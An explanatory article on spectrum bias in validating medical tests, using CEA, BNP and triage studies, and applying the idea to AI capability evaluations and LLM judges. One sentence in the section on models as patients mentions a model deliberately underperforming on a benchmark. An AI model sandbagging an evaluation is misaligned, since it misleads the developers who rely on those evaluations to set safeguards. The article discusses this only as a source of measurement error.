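# Spectrum Bias and Case Mix in Validating Medical Tests and AI Evaluations

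## Spectrum bias, case mix and AI evaluations as tests

Spectrum bias is the error of measuring a test's accuracy in one group of cases and assuming that the figure holds in a group with a different case mix. A group's case mix is its make-up by severity, difficulty and whatever else affects the result. The term "spectrum bias" comes from medicine, where a test may easily tell very sick patients from healthy volunteers but do badly on the patients a doctor is unsure about. The same error can occur wherever someone draws a verdict from a measurement, including in developers' evaluations of AI systems.

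An early blood test for bowel cancer shows the problem. In the mid-1960s, Phil Gold and a colleague in Montreal described carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a substance they had found in gut tumours and fetal gut. A blood test for CEA followed in 1969 and was positive in 35 of 36 patients with cancer of the colon or rectum and in no healthy person. Word soon spread that "the definitive test for bowel cancer was at hand", as Gold and Goldenberg recalled in *The Carcinoembryonic Antigen (CEA)* (1997).

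*Evaluation of a radioimmunoassay for carcinoembryonic antigen of the human digestive system* (LeBel, Deodhar and Brown, 1972) tested a modified version of the assay on 154 people at the Cleveland Clinic. It was positive in 46 of 56 patients with colorectal cancer and 2 of 14 healthy people, so it separated these two groups fairly well. But it was also positive in 28 of 38 patients who had colitis, ileitis or diverticulitis and no sign of cancer. When doctors suspect bowel cancer, the hard part is telling it from colitis, and they seldom need help telling it from good health.

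### The measures

Such a study needs a reference standard, the best available way of establishing the true state. In Cleveland, the standard was microscopic examination of tissue or, for patients who had no operation, enough clinical and laboratory evidence to support a final diagnosis. The study also needs a cutoff, the score at which a test result changes from negative to positive. LeBel and colleagues chose 1 nanogram of CEA per millilitre. Comparing their cancer patients with their healthy volunteers gives a two-by-two table.

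| | Colorectal cancer | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 46 | 2 |
| Test negative | 10 | 12 |

Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that test positive, here 46/56, or 82%. Specificity is the share of actual negatives that test negative, here 12/14, or 86%.

Likelihood ratios combine sensitivity and specificity. The positive likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), here 5.75, so a positive result is 5.75 times as likely in a person with the cancer as in a person without it. The negative likelihood ratio is (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity, here 0.21. Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by the ratio for the result gives the odds after it. If a patient's chance of cancer is 50% before the test (odds of 1 to 1), a positive result raises the odds to 5.75 to 1, or a chance of 85%.

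The diagnostic odds ratio summarizes the whole table in one number, which is 1 for an uninformative test. It is the odds of a positive test among actual positives (46 to 10) divided by the odds among actual negatives (2 to 12), which comes to 27.6.

If the 38 patients with inflamed bowels replace the healthy volunteers in the right-hand column, sensitivity stays at 82%, since the cancer patients are the same people. Specificity drops to 26% (10/38), even though the assay and cutoff are unchanged. The positive likelihood ratio falls to 1.11 and the diagnostic odds ratio to 1.6, and a positive result raises a 50% chance of cancer only to 53%. Fourteen healthy people are too few to estimate the first set of figures precisely, but the gap between the two sets is far too wide for chance to explain.

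Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the cutoff. Gold and Goldenberg cite two large surveys of apparently healthy people in which 85 to 87% had CEA levels below 2.5 nanograms per millilitre and 95 to 98% had levels below 5. Raising the cutoff from 2.5 to 5 therefore increases specificity but misses more cancers. The AUC, or "area under the curve", removes this dependence on a single cutoff. It is the chance that a random case with the condition scores higher than a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. The AUC still depends on which people are tested. If ties count as half, the Cleveland results (recorded only as positive or negative) give an AUC of 0.84 against the healthy volunteers and 0.54 against the patients with inflamed bowels.

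### Where the idea came from

By the late 1970s, many medical tests had, like CEA, been introduced with optimism and then proved valueless. *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (Ransohoff and Feinstein, 1978) reviewed a series of investigations to find out why, and identified two problems. One was a failure to choose "an appropriately broad spectrum" of patients, both among those with the disease and among those without it. The other was a failure to keep the reading of the test independent of the diagnosis, so that knowledge of one could influence the other. The paper's two chosen examples were CEA and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, a blood test for bacterial infection.

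Feinstein had described what counts as appropriately broad three years earlier, in *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests* (1975). He wrote that a study should include people who have the disease without symptoms, and people who together show the full range of its symptoms. Among people without the disease, it should include some whose other illnesses cause similar symptoms, and some whose illnesses affect the same part of the body or disturb the same laboratory values. He called the range of abnormalities that a disease can produce its "medical spectrum", and used "diagnostic co-morbidity" for the other diseases that a doctor might mistake for it.

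Feinstein illustrated the danger with an imaginary cancer test that actually responds to malnutrition. Researchers try it on hospital patients with cancer, many of them malnourished, and on well-fed technicians and secretaries. Sensitivity and specificity are both high. After adopting the test, doctors find that it misses cancer in people who are eating well and gives false positives in malnourished patients with strokes or chronic heart disease.

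His imaginary researchers used what methodologists now call a two-gate design, or diagnostic case-control study, which recruits known positives and known negatives separately. Because the organisers of such a study do not start with people whose disease status is unknown, they tend to pick subjects whose status is more clear-cut than it would be in practice, according to *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a University of California, San Francisco course text.

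With CEA, the spectrum mattered both among patients with cancer and among those without it. According to Gold and Goldenberg, the share of positive results among people with colon cancer rises from 20% at the earliest of the four Dukes stages to 90% at the last. (The Cleveland group found no link between stage and CEA level in its own patients, though another group did.) Among people without cancer, the severity of their other disease seems to matter too. Moore and colleagues had found a positive CEA result in only one of 41 patients with colitis, and that patient turned out to have cancer. LeBel and colleagues thought it might be significant that their own patients were extremely ill and needed surgery, while most of Moore's were outpatients. The two laboratories did not use identical assays, so severity may not be the whole explanation. Still, a control group evidently needs a more specific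 description than "patients with colitis."

In Ransohoff and Feinstein's analysis, a narrow spectrum can inflate a test's performance both at ruling a condition out and at ruling it in. Ruling out a condition with a low score depends mainly on sensitivity, because every missed case is among the negatives. Ruling it in with a high score depends mainly on specificity. A test may be adequate for ruling in but poor for ruling out. Benign conditions rarely push CEA above 10 nanograms per millilitre, so a very high level is strong evidence of cancer in a patient whom doctors already suspect of having it. But a low level does little to rule out cancer if four out of five early cancers produce one. A test may therefore have separate cutoffs for ruling out and ruling in, with scores between them treated as indeterminate.

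### Effect or bias

Spectrum bias is easy to confuse with a better-known problem, the influence of prevalence. Feinstein gave the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In a group of 50 sick and 100 well people, 82% of the positive results are correct. In a group of 20 sick and 200 well people, only 47% are. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, so a doctor who knows the prevalence can correct for it with simple arithmetic. This correction fails when the case mix changes sensitivity and specificity themselves.

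Researchers disagree about whether "bias" is the right word for such a change. Mulherin and Miller (2002), in *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?*, proposed "spectrum effect" instead, and advised researchers to report accuracy separately for different subgroups as far as sample size allows. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, also prefer "spectrum effect", because they consider the variation inherent in how tests perform. For example, if a test detects 20% of early cancers and 90% of late ones, a researcher who reports either figure as the sensitivity for its own group has made no mistake.

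The mistake is to assume that a test's accuracy in one group of patients will hold in another. In a hypothetical example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, a family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and sore throats, about 10% of whom have one. One report compared infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and found sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. On those figures, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection. A second report tested the general population and found 72% and 92%, which lowers the chance to 50%. The doctor's decision about antibiotics could easily depend on which report they read. Even a study with a broad sample can mislead in this way. Willis (2008), in *Spectrum bias*, points out that studies tend to report weighted averages across broad populations, while a doctor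 needs to know how the test performs in the patient's subgroup.

Elie and Coste (2008) define spectrum bias more narrowly in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*. They call a difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups a spectrum effect, and count it as spectrum bias only if the likelihood ratios also differ, because those determine how much a result changes the probability of disease. They applied this rule to 1,781 French women who had all had both a cervical smear and the reference standard, an examination of the cervix with a biopsy if it showed anything abnormal. The smear had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 94% among women attending for routine screening, compared with 93% and 60% among women referred because of an earlier abnormal smear. The positive likelihood ratio was 12.3 in the screening group and 2.3 in the referred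 group, so the setting counted as a source of bias. Age did not count as one because, although it affected sensitivity or specificity, Elie and Coste found no effect on the likelihood ratios after adjusting for other factors.

That last distinction, between an effect and a bias, is weak. The positive and negative likelihood ratios (LR+ and LR−) of a yes-or-no test determine its sensitivity and specificity exactly, so neither can change unless at least one ratio changes. Specificity, for example, equals (LR+ − 1)/(LR+ − LR−). An effect without a bias must therefore change the ratios too little to matter or too little for the study to detect. Before adjustment, the positive ratio was 11.7 in women under 35 and 6.8 in older women, and Elie and Coste themselves warn that statistical tests for such interactions have little power.

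Their data do show the second of the two problems described in 1978. When pathologists read the same slides without knowing the women's histories, the setting was no longer a source of bias. Some of the apparent change in the test was therefore probably due to differences in what its readers already knew about the women.

The wider usage is more practical, and it keeps both "spectrum effect" and "spectrum bias". A spectrum effect is a real change in a test's accuracy from one case mix to another. Spectrum bias is the error of assuming that accuracy measured in one case mix holds in a different one. The difference between CEA's specificity of 86% in healthy people and 26% in people with inflamed bowels is a spectrum effect, and it would be spectrum bias to quote the 86% to a patient with colitis.

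### Models and outputs as patients

In AI evaluation, the "patient" may be a whole model. Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Many have published a capability threshold, the level of such an ability at which they require stronger safeguards. The true state is whether the model has reached that threshold. Sensitivity is the share of models at or above the threshold that the evaluation flags, and specificity is the share of models below it that the evaluation clears. A borderline case is a model just above or below the threshold.

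*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common kinds of assessment that differ in how close they come to the true state. The least demanding compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe. The next checks for skills that experts regard as bottlenecks, such as guiding a novice through laboratory procedures. The most direct simulates a large part of a threat by having novices attempt the key steps with and without the model, and measures how much the model raises their success rate.

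Benchmarks belong to the class that Feinstein called surrogate tests, which detect something other than the disease in the hope that it indicates the disease. Factors other than a model's capability can affect its benchmark score, much as malnutrition can affect a surrogate medical test. A model may score well because the questions were in its training data, or badly because it refuses to answer or deliberately underperforms. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check for each of these. The simulated threat is the closest thing to a reference standard, but nobody can confirm its result by letting the real event happen.

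The benchmark comparison is mainly useful for ruling a capability out. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it can usually establish that a model behind the frontier has not reached a threshold. Models that it cannot clear go on to the more demanding assessments. A high benchmark score is therefore a reason to test further and does not establish that the model has the capability.

Validating such an evaluation on one obviously weak model and one obviously strong one would be like running a two-gate study with one person in each group. Medical researchers can fix this by recruiting more people, but an AI developer has a limited number of models, many of them successive versions of one another. Few of these models have undergone any test as thorough as a simulated threat.

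The other kind of patient is a single output, such as a translation, a summary or an answer to a question. Here the test is an automatic metric or a second model acting as judge, and cases are plentiful. The reference standard is usually the judgment of human experts, but some outputs have a firmer one, such as a sound set of checks that a program passes or fails. The evaluator also has to decide which state counts as positive. If a judge is meant to detect faulty answers, its sensitivity is the share of faulty answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound answers it passes. As in medicine, the reference standard must be independent of the test, and it no longer is if the experts see the judge's score before giving their own opinion.

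Often a judge must decide which of two outputs is better, and the pair corresponds to the patient in a medical test. A fluent translation paired with a garbled one is an easy case, like advanced cancer compared with a healthy volunteer. Two competent translations that differ slightly in meaning are a borderline case. Experts may disagree about such pairs, so some of the judge's apparent errors are really faults in the reference standard.

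## Why errors cluster near the cutoff

Doctors diagnose diabetes when a patient's fasting blood glucose reaches 7.0 millimoles per litre. A person at 7.1 is hardly different from a person at 6.9, but only the first has the condition. A laboratory's reading is slightly above or below the true level. If the true level is 12, an error of 0.5 leaves the diagnosis unchanged, but at 7.1 the same error can reverse it.

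### A true level read with error

Usher-Smith and colleagues describe this situation with a simple model, similar to one Brenner and Gefeller demonstrated in 1997. Each case has a true level, X, and has the condition if X is at or above a dividing line. The test's reading, Z, is X plus some error. X can be a physical quantity, such as glucose or blood pressure, or a risk, such as a person's true chance of developing heart disease within ten years. When X is a risk, Z is the estimate from a risk calculator.

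Suppose that the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with standard deviation s, and that the test's cutoff is exactly at the dividing line. The probability that the test misclassifies a case at distance d from the line is then

Φ(−d/s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The probability is 50% for a case right at the line, 16% at a distance of one standard deviation, 2.3% at two and 0.1% at three. If s were 0.5 for glucose readings, the test would miss 16% of people whose true level was 7.5 and 2.3% of those at 8.0, but practically nobody at 10.

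Sensitivity and specificity are averages of these probabilities over the people in the study:

- Sensitivity = 1 − the average of Φ(−d/s) over cases with the condition
- Specificity = 1 − the average of Φ(−d/s) over cases without it

Although s is a property of the test, each value of d depends on which cases the study includes. If all the diabetics in a study have a true glucose of 8.5, the test's sensitivity is 99.9%. If half of them have a true glucose of 7.25 instead, sensitivity drops to about 85%, even though the laboratory and cutoff are unchanged.

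Nearly all errors occur close to the cutoff. If cases are spread evenly on both sides of it, 79% of the misclassified ones lie within one standard deviation of the test's measurement error (s) from the cutoff, and 98% lie within two. The share of all cases that the test misclassifies is roughly 0.8 × s × the density of cases at the cutoff. For example, if s is 0.5 and each unit of glucose near the cutoff contains 10% of the sample, the test misclassifies about 4% of the sample. A researcher can therefore halve the error rate by using a test with half the measurement error or by halving the share of borderline patients in the sample, but only the better test makes results more accurate for borderline patients in the clinic.

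### One peak or two

Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two kinds of population. In the first, true levels have a single peak, as in a general population, and the dividing line cuts through the slope of the curve, where many people are close to it. In the second, true levels have a peak on each side of the line, with few people in between. The researchers note that a case-control study can produce the second shape by taking its cases from a hospital and its controls from the community.

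When 20% of people had the disease, sensitivity and specificity were 85% and 95% in the single-peaked population, and 98% and 99% in the two-peaked one. Among 1,000 people, that means 30 missed cases and 40 false alarms in the single-peaked population, compared with 4 and 8 in the two-peaked one. The authors attribute the difference to the two-peaked population having fewer people close to the threshold.

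They link the same two simulations to the family doctor described earlier, for whom a positive result meant a 78% or a 50% chance of infection, depending on the report. But the 50% figure does not quite fit the simulation. It depends on a specificity of 92% at a prevalence of 10%. In the single-peaked population, specificity rises as prevalence falls, so at 10% prevalence it should be above the 95% found at 20%. With a specificity of 95%, the chance of infection would be 62%. The two reports would still disagree, but by less than in the example.

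### Why prevalence is a different matter

In the single-peaked simulation, the researchers lowered the prevalence by sliding the whole curve away from the dividing line. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose, each by about 30% over the range they tried, and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold. This seems to contradict the textbook rule that prevalence does not affect sensitivity and specificity.

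The rule does hold when only the ratio of positives to negatives changes, as it did between Feinstein's two groups. For example, a pregnancy test might be positive in 95 of 100 pregnant women at one clinic. If a second clinic sees four times as many pregnant women at the same stages of pregnancy, the test is positive in 380 of 400, which is still 95%. In the formula, each average includes more or fewer cases, but the mix of distances is the same.

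Suppose the 95% is an average, because the test detects 99% of established pregnancies but only 60% of very early ones, and one pregnant woman in ten comes in very early. If four in ten pregnant women at a third clinic come in very early, sensitivity there falls to 83%, whatever the prevalence. When a disease is defined by a cutoff on a single-peaked distribution, shifting the distribution changes both the ratio of cases to non-cases and their distances from the cutoff. As the disease becomes rarer, the remaining cases are on average closer to the cutoff.

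In practice, prevalence and case mix often change together, so a change in prevalence is a warning that the case mix may have changed too. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review by Leeflang and others of 23 meta-analyses, which found a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about a third of them. Pooled specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point that prevalence rose, which is the direction the single-peaked simulation predicts. At that rate, specificity would be 2 to 10 points lower where prevalence is 20 points higher.

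### Pass marks

Examiners have used the same formula to estimate how many candidates wrongly pass or fail. *Computing the Expected Proportions of Misclassified Examinees* (Rudner, 2001) gives the example of a simulated 50-question exam with a high reliability of 0.92 and a pass mark at about the 40th percentile of ability. The exam classifies 88.5% of candidates correctly, but it fails 8.5% of those who deserve to pass and passes 15.8% of those who deserve to fail.

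Moving the pass mark reduces one type of error but increases the other. When Rudner lowers the mark slightly and keeps the required ability the same, the exam wrongly fails 4.6% of candidates who have that ability and wrongly passes 23.8% of those who don't.

Resits correct fewer wrongful failures than Rudner calculates. Rudner assumes that results on different occasions are independent, and calculates that only 0.06% of able candidates would fail three times running (8.5% cubed). This treats every able candidate as having the same 8.5% chance of failure. In the model, most failures belong to candidates just above the cutoff, whose chance of failing is close to 50% each time. Cubing each candidate's own chance of failure and then averaging gives about 0.9%, some 15 times as high. Retesting quickly corrects errors about candidates far from the cutoff, but there are few of those errors.

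### A 200-item AI evaluation

Suppose a developer tests AI models on 200 questions and treats a score of 50% or more as a sign that a model has reached a capability threshold. Each model has a true score, the score its real capability warrants. Two kinds of error can make the observed score differ from the true score.

Sampling error arises because a different set of 200 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. If a model answers a proportion p of these questions correctly, the standard deviation of this error is √(p(1 − p)/200), or about 3.5 percentage points near the pass mark. A model with a true score of 30% is about six standard deviations below the mark, so the test almost never misclassifies it. A model with a true score of 48% is only 0.57 standard deviations below, and the test wrongly flags it 29% of the time.

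Mapping error arises because scores depend on factors other than capability, such as familiar questions or the tools the developer gave the model. Suppose mapping error has a standard deviation of 8 points. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total near the pass mark is √(3.5² + 8²), or 8.7 points. The chance of misclassification rises to about 1% for the model at 30% and 41% for the model at 48%.

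The table shows how often the test would wrongly flag models with various true scores, and how those rates would change if the test had ten times as many questions.

| True score | 200 items, sampling error only | 200 items, both errors | 2,000 items, sampling error only | 2,000 items, both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | under 0.1% | 1% | under 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 40% | 0.2% | 13% | under 0.1% | 11% |
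| 45% | 8% | 28% | under 0.1% | 27% |
| 48% | 29% | 41% | 4% | 40% |

With 2,000 questions, sampling error nearly disappears, but mapping error does not change. For the model at 48%, the 1,800 extra questions reduce the risk of a wrong verdict by about one percentage point.

Testing an obviously weak and an obviously strong model would not reveal the problem. With both errors present, a model with a true score of 20% or 80% gets the wrong verdict about once in 5,000 tests. The evaluation would separate the two models perfectly, but the developer would learn almost nothing about how often it misjudges a model at 45%.

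### How large the errors are in practice

The 8-point standard deviation is an assumption, but research on AI agents gives some idea of scale. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two coding models on 50 tasks with three different harnesses, the software that supplies a model's tools and controls when it stops. Each model's pass rate differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses. Eight points is only four of the 50 tasks, so part of the difference could be chance, and a standard deviation of 8 points would be too high for the harness alone. But mapping error has other sources, and the gap between a benchmark score and what a model could do in the real world is hard to measure.

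Running the same test again also changes the score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at the software problems in SWE-Bench-Verified and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*). This variation averages out over repeated runs, so it behaves like sampling error.

Whether sampling error matters depends on the claim. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a particular benchmark from its generalized accuracy, and advises evaluators to say which they mean because the two need different estimates of uncertainty. If the claim concerns only those 200 questions, the choice of questions introduces no error, but it can introduce error into a claim about a dangerous capability, which extends well beyond them.

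AI judges add an error that more questions cannot remove. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 scores that nine judges gave to dozens of AI systems on a scale from 0 to 5. Some judges consistently rated a particular system higher or lower than the other judges did. With one judge and 30 questions, the smallest difference between two systems that the method could reliably detect was 0.58 to 1.24 points, depending on the question set. With unlimited questions, it would still be 0.40 to 1.09 points.

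Adding judges reduces this error, and so does changing their task. When the judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, their disagreements about particular systems became very small compared with the real differences between systems. However, in these comparisons a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

The usual confidence interval leaves out such errors because it accounts only for the sampling of questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports simulations in which nominal 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew. The extra items narrowed the interval around an estimate that the choice of judge and prompt had shifted away from the true value.

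Messing also found the clustering that the latent-level model predicts. In a sample from AILuminate, a benchmark for unsafe chatbot responses, 94% of responses were safe, most of them clearly so. The variation in ratings was concentrated in the other 6%, borderline cases where the judges disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate. Differences in the judges' overall leniency accounted for 44% of the uncertainty in the final score, and disagreements about particular items accounted for another 17%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but cost nine times as much.

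The results were different for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam scored with an answer key instead of a judge. Changes in prompt wording moved accuracy only between 83.9% and 85.3%, and most of the uncertainty came from the choice of questions, so adding questions was worthwhile. An evaluator needs a small pilot study to find out which source of error is largest. But as Messing points out, this kind of analysis concerns only reliability. Checking whether the judges are correct and whether the benchmark covers the right ability requires outside evidence.

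### Where the model breaks down

The latent-level model assumes a continuous condition and random errors of the same size at every level. Some conditions are two-valued, such as whether a woman is pregnant or whether a program passes a given set of checks. But the test may still respond to something continuous, such as the amount of hormone in the urine or how conspicuous a bug is. The formula can then work if d is a distance on that scale.

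Errors unrelated to distance are a more serious problem. B-type natriuretic peptide, a blood marker for heart failure, also rises in kidney failure. A patient with a healthy heart and failing kidneys is far from the dividing line but may still test positive. Likewise, an AI model far above a capability threshold will score far below the cutoff if it refuses to answer the questions. The formula would give such an error a negligible probability, and repeating the test would produce the same wrong answer.

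Some tests even do worse at the extreme. Usher-Smith and colleagues suggest that a pregnancy test would look better in an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, which includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy. That is reasonable for a good test, but the pathologist Ann Gronowski found that some tests gave false negatives in women five or more weeks pregnant, according to Washington University School of Medicine's *Flaw in many home pregnancy tests can return false negative results*. Hormone levels are very high by then, but a degraded fragment of the hormone also becomes more common as pregnancy advances. In some devices, this fragment takes the place of the intact hormone without triggering the coloured line. Of 11 common hospital tests, nine were susceptible to some degree, and the worst missed 5% of urine samples from pregnant women.

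*Spurious Serum Hormone Immunoassay Results* describes a similar fault in some blood tests, called the "hook effect". These tests trap a hormone between two antibodies. An extremely high hormone level can saturate both antibodies separately, so that fewer hormone molecules bind to both and the reading is falsely low. This can happen with prolactin in patients who have large pituitary tumours. If laboratory staff suspect it, they dilute the sample, and the measured level goes up. A validation study confined to borderline patients would miss this fault, which is a good reason to include some extreme cases.

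### Triage by chatbots

Medical triage, the task of deciding how urgently someone needs care, can be used to test whether borderline cases are harder for AI systems too. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave 15 chatbots 112 written psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency. From most to least urgent, the chatbots were right on 94.4% of emergencies, 52.4% of cases that needed an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, 19.6% of cases that needed one within a week, and 46.2% of routine cases.

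Random error near the dividing lines explains only part of this pattern. Of the 786 mistakes, 763 rated the case too urgent, a tendency that helps on emergencies because no higher level exists. The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency fairly consistently but put the boundaries between levels in different places. When the researchers relabelled each chatbot's answers to correct for this, accuracy improved and the chatbots missed no more emergencies than before. Much of the error therefore came from misplaced cutoffs, which a developer can fix without making the readings more precise. The clinicians who rated the same cases also disagreed more about the two middle levels, so some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the reference standard.

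Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on 60 cases written by clinicians, and their results, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, seem to show the opposite. As Weilnhammer and colleagues summarize it, the product was most accurate at the intermediate levels of a similar four-level scale and rated 51.6% of emergencies as less urgent than they were.

That percentage comes from only four cases, according to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). Two were cases of asthma and two were of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each case had 16 variants, and 33 of the 64 responses were errors, 28 of them on the asthma cases. For 24 of the other cases, the scoring accepted either of two neighbouring triage levels, so a chatbot had more room for error on those than on the four emergencies.

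Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the basic versions of the four emergency cases to six other AI models. With the original prompt, the models underrated the urgency in 17% of responses, all on the asthma case without measurements. When the same cases were written as ordinary patient messages, the rate was 50% when the models answered in prose and 21% when they had to answer with a single letter. The prose answers typically advised the patient to be seen the same day and to go to an emergency department if certain signs appeared. The AI judges scored this advice as one level below an emergency.

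The asthma patient could still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses, and the physician who audited the answers did not accept that "emergency" was the only defensible label. A case in the top category can still be close to the cutoff, and this one probably was. The ChatGPT Health result is therefore weak evidence that extreme cases are harder, though Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test that product themselves.

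*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested three chatbots on 150 respiratory scenarios, 50 of them high-risk. All three did worse on the high-risk scenarios. ChatGPT-5.5 gave an acceptable recommendation in 84% of them and 91% of the others, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 72% and 87%, and Grok 4.1 in 62% and 82%. However, "high-risk" describes the danger to the patient, and a dangerous case can be either obvious or borderline. To tell whether closeness to the cutoff made these cases harder, researchers would have to record it separately from risk, for example by asking several clinicians to rate each scenario and noting how far they agreed.

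## How severe cases and healthy controls inflate accuracy

A two-gate study selects people with the condition separately from people without it, and the most convenient people to recruit are at the extremes. Hospitals have plenty of patients with advanced disease and a clear diagnosis, and healthy volunteers are even easier to find. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe the patients in such studies as "the sickest of the sick" and the controls as the "healthiest of the healthy". Severe cases raise sensitivity, and healthy controls raise specificity.

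The two effects multiply, because the diagnostic odds ratio is a product:

Diagnostic odds ratio = sensitivity/(1 − sensitivity) × specificity/(1 − specificity)

The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of a correct result in people with the condition multiplied by the odds of a correct result in people without it. If a test has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity in the patients for whom doctors would use it, both odds are 4 and the ratio is 16. Suppose that severe cases double the first odds and healthy controls triple the second. Sensitivity rises only to 89% and specificity to 92%, but the diagnostic odds ratio rises to 96, six times what it should be.

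### Severe cases

Many tests respond to something that increases as a disease advances. The sensitivity measured in a study is then an average across stages, weighted by the number of patients at each stage. CEA, for example, is positive in 20% of colon cancers at the earliest stage and 90% at the last. A sample split evenly between those two stages would give a sensitivity of 55%. A sample with nine late cancers for every early one would give 83%, although the test would still miss four out of five of the early cancers that screening is meant to find.

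Symptoms can have a similar effect. Pavlou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of MRI for detecting ruptured silicone breast implants. Accuracy in studies of patients with symptoms was 14 times that in studies of patients without symptoms, and twice that in studies that included both. A 14-fold difference makes sense only for a measure such as the diagnostic odds ratio. A radiologist who applied the figures from symptomatic patients to routine screening would badly overestimate the scan's accuracy.

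Researchers who study drugged driving can set the severity of impairment by choosing the dose, whereas medical researchers have to take the severity of a disease as they find it. Some American police officers train as "drug recognition experts", who question, search and physically examine a suspect and then give an opinion on whether drugs have impaired the person's driving. In *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, Kane (2013) assessed the research that prosecutors commonly cite as proof that the method works.

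One of the three was a laboratory study at Johns Hopkins in which volunteers took measured doses of drugs. For every drug the researchers tried at two doses, the officers were worse at spotting people who had taken the lower one. But the accuracies the study highlighted came from doses three and six times the usual prescription level. The volunteers were also healthy young men who had passed the standard roadside sobriety test and then practised it. Older, ill or clumsy drivers are more likely to fail that test when sober, so the study probably overestimated specificity as well as sensitivity.

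The other two studies took place in the field, but they included only drivers whom police had already arrested for impaired driving. In one, the researchers also required that the impairment be apparent on a "cursory exam", and 72% of the drivers had taken more than one drug. Kane points out that other officers had recognised these people as impaired before the experts examined them. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well an expert would do with a driver who has taken a moderate dose of one drug and seems slightly unwell.

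### Healthy controls

A healthy volunteer has neither the disease nor the conditions that can be mistaken for it. People who come to a clinic and turn out not to have the disease usually have another condition that brought them there. In the Cleveland CEA study, replacing the healthy volunteers with patients who had inflamed bowels reduced the diagnostic odds ratio 17-fold.

The effect is often much smaller. *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, evaluated a blood marker for sepsis. Doctors need to tell sepsis from severe inflammation without infection. The AUC was 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.92) in six trials whose controls included some healthy people, and 0.85 (0.82 to 0.88) in four trials whose controls all had inflammation without infection. The meta-analysts called these results similar and did not test the difference, but a rough calculation from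 the two intervals puts it at 2.7 standard errors, which would be unusual by chance. An AUC of 0.85 means that the marker wrongly ranks 15% of pairs of one sepsis patient and one control, compared with 10% at 0.90, so the trials with healthy controls understated the errors by a third.

Using healthy controls should hardly inflate the accuracy of some tests. Xpert assays detect the DNA of the tuberculosis bacterium, and a slipped disc or a spinal tumour does not put that DNA into a patient's spine, so patients with these conditions should be hardly more likely than healthy people to get a false positive. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled nine studies, four of which had controls who were not suspected of having tuberculosis. Without those four, sensitivity was 80%, specificity was 99% and the diagnostic odds ratio was 280, and the reviewers concluded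 that removing them had made no material difference. That fits the biology, but five studies are too few to confirm it. The interval around the odds ratio runs from 69 to 1,130, so a threefold inflation could have gone undetected.

### Breathless patients and BNP

The alternative to a two-gate study is to recruit people with suspected disease. Researchers enrol everyone who arrives with a certain complaint, give them all the test and find out afterwards who had the disease. Nobody picks the cases for being severe or the controls for being healthy. This design also shows how common the disease is among such patients. A two-gate study cannot show this, as *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* notes, so it cannot provide the probability of disease after a positive or negative result.

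The heart's ventricles release B-type natriuretic peptide (BNP), a blood marker for heart failure, when pressure or excess fluid stretches them. Between 1999 and 2000, a study of BNP at seven centres in the United States and Europe enrolled 1,586 people who had come to an emergency department with acute breathlessness. The treating doctors estimated each patient's probability of heart failure without seeing the BNP result. About 30 days later, two cardiologists, who had not seen it either, reviewed the records and decided whether heart failure had caused the breathlessness. *Rapid measurement of B-type natriuretic peptide in the emergency diagnosis of heart failure* (2002), by Maisel and colleagues, reported that the test had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 76% at a cutoff of 100 picograms per millilitre.

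Many of these patients did not need the test. McCullough, Nowak and colleagues (2002), in *B-Type Natriuretic Peptide and Clinical Judgment in Emergency Diagnosis of Heart Failure*, analysed the 1,538 patients for whom a doctor had recorded an estimated probability of heart failure. The estimate was 20% or less for 721 patients and 80% or more for 390. The other 427 (28%) were in the uncertain range between.

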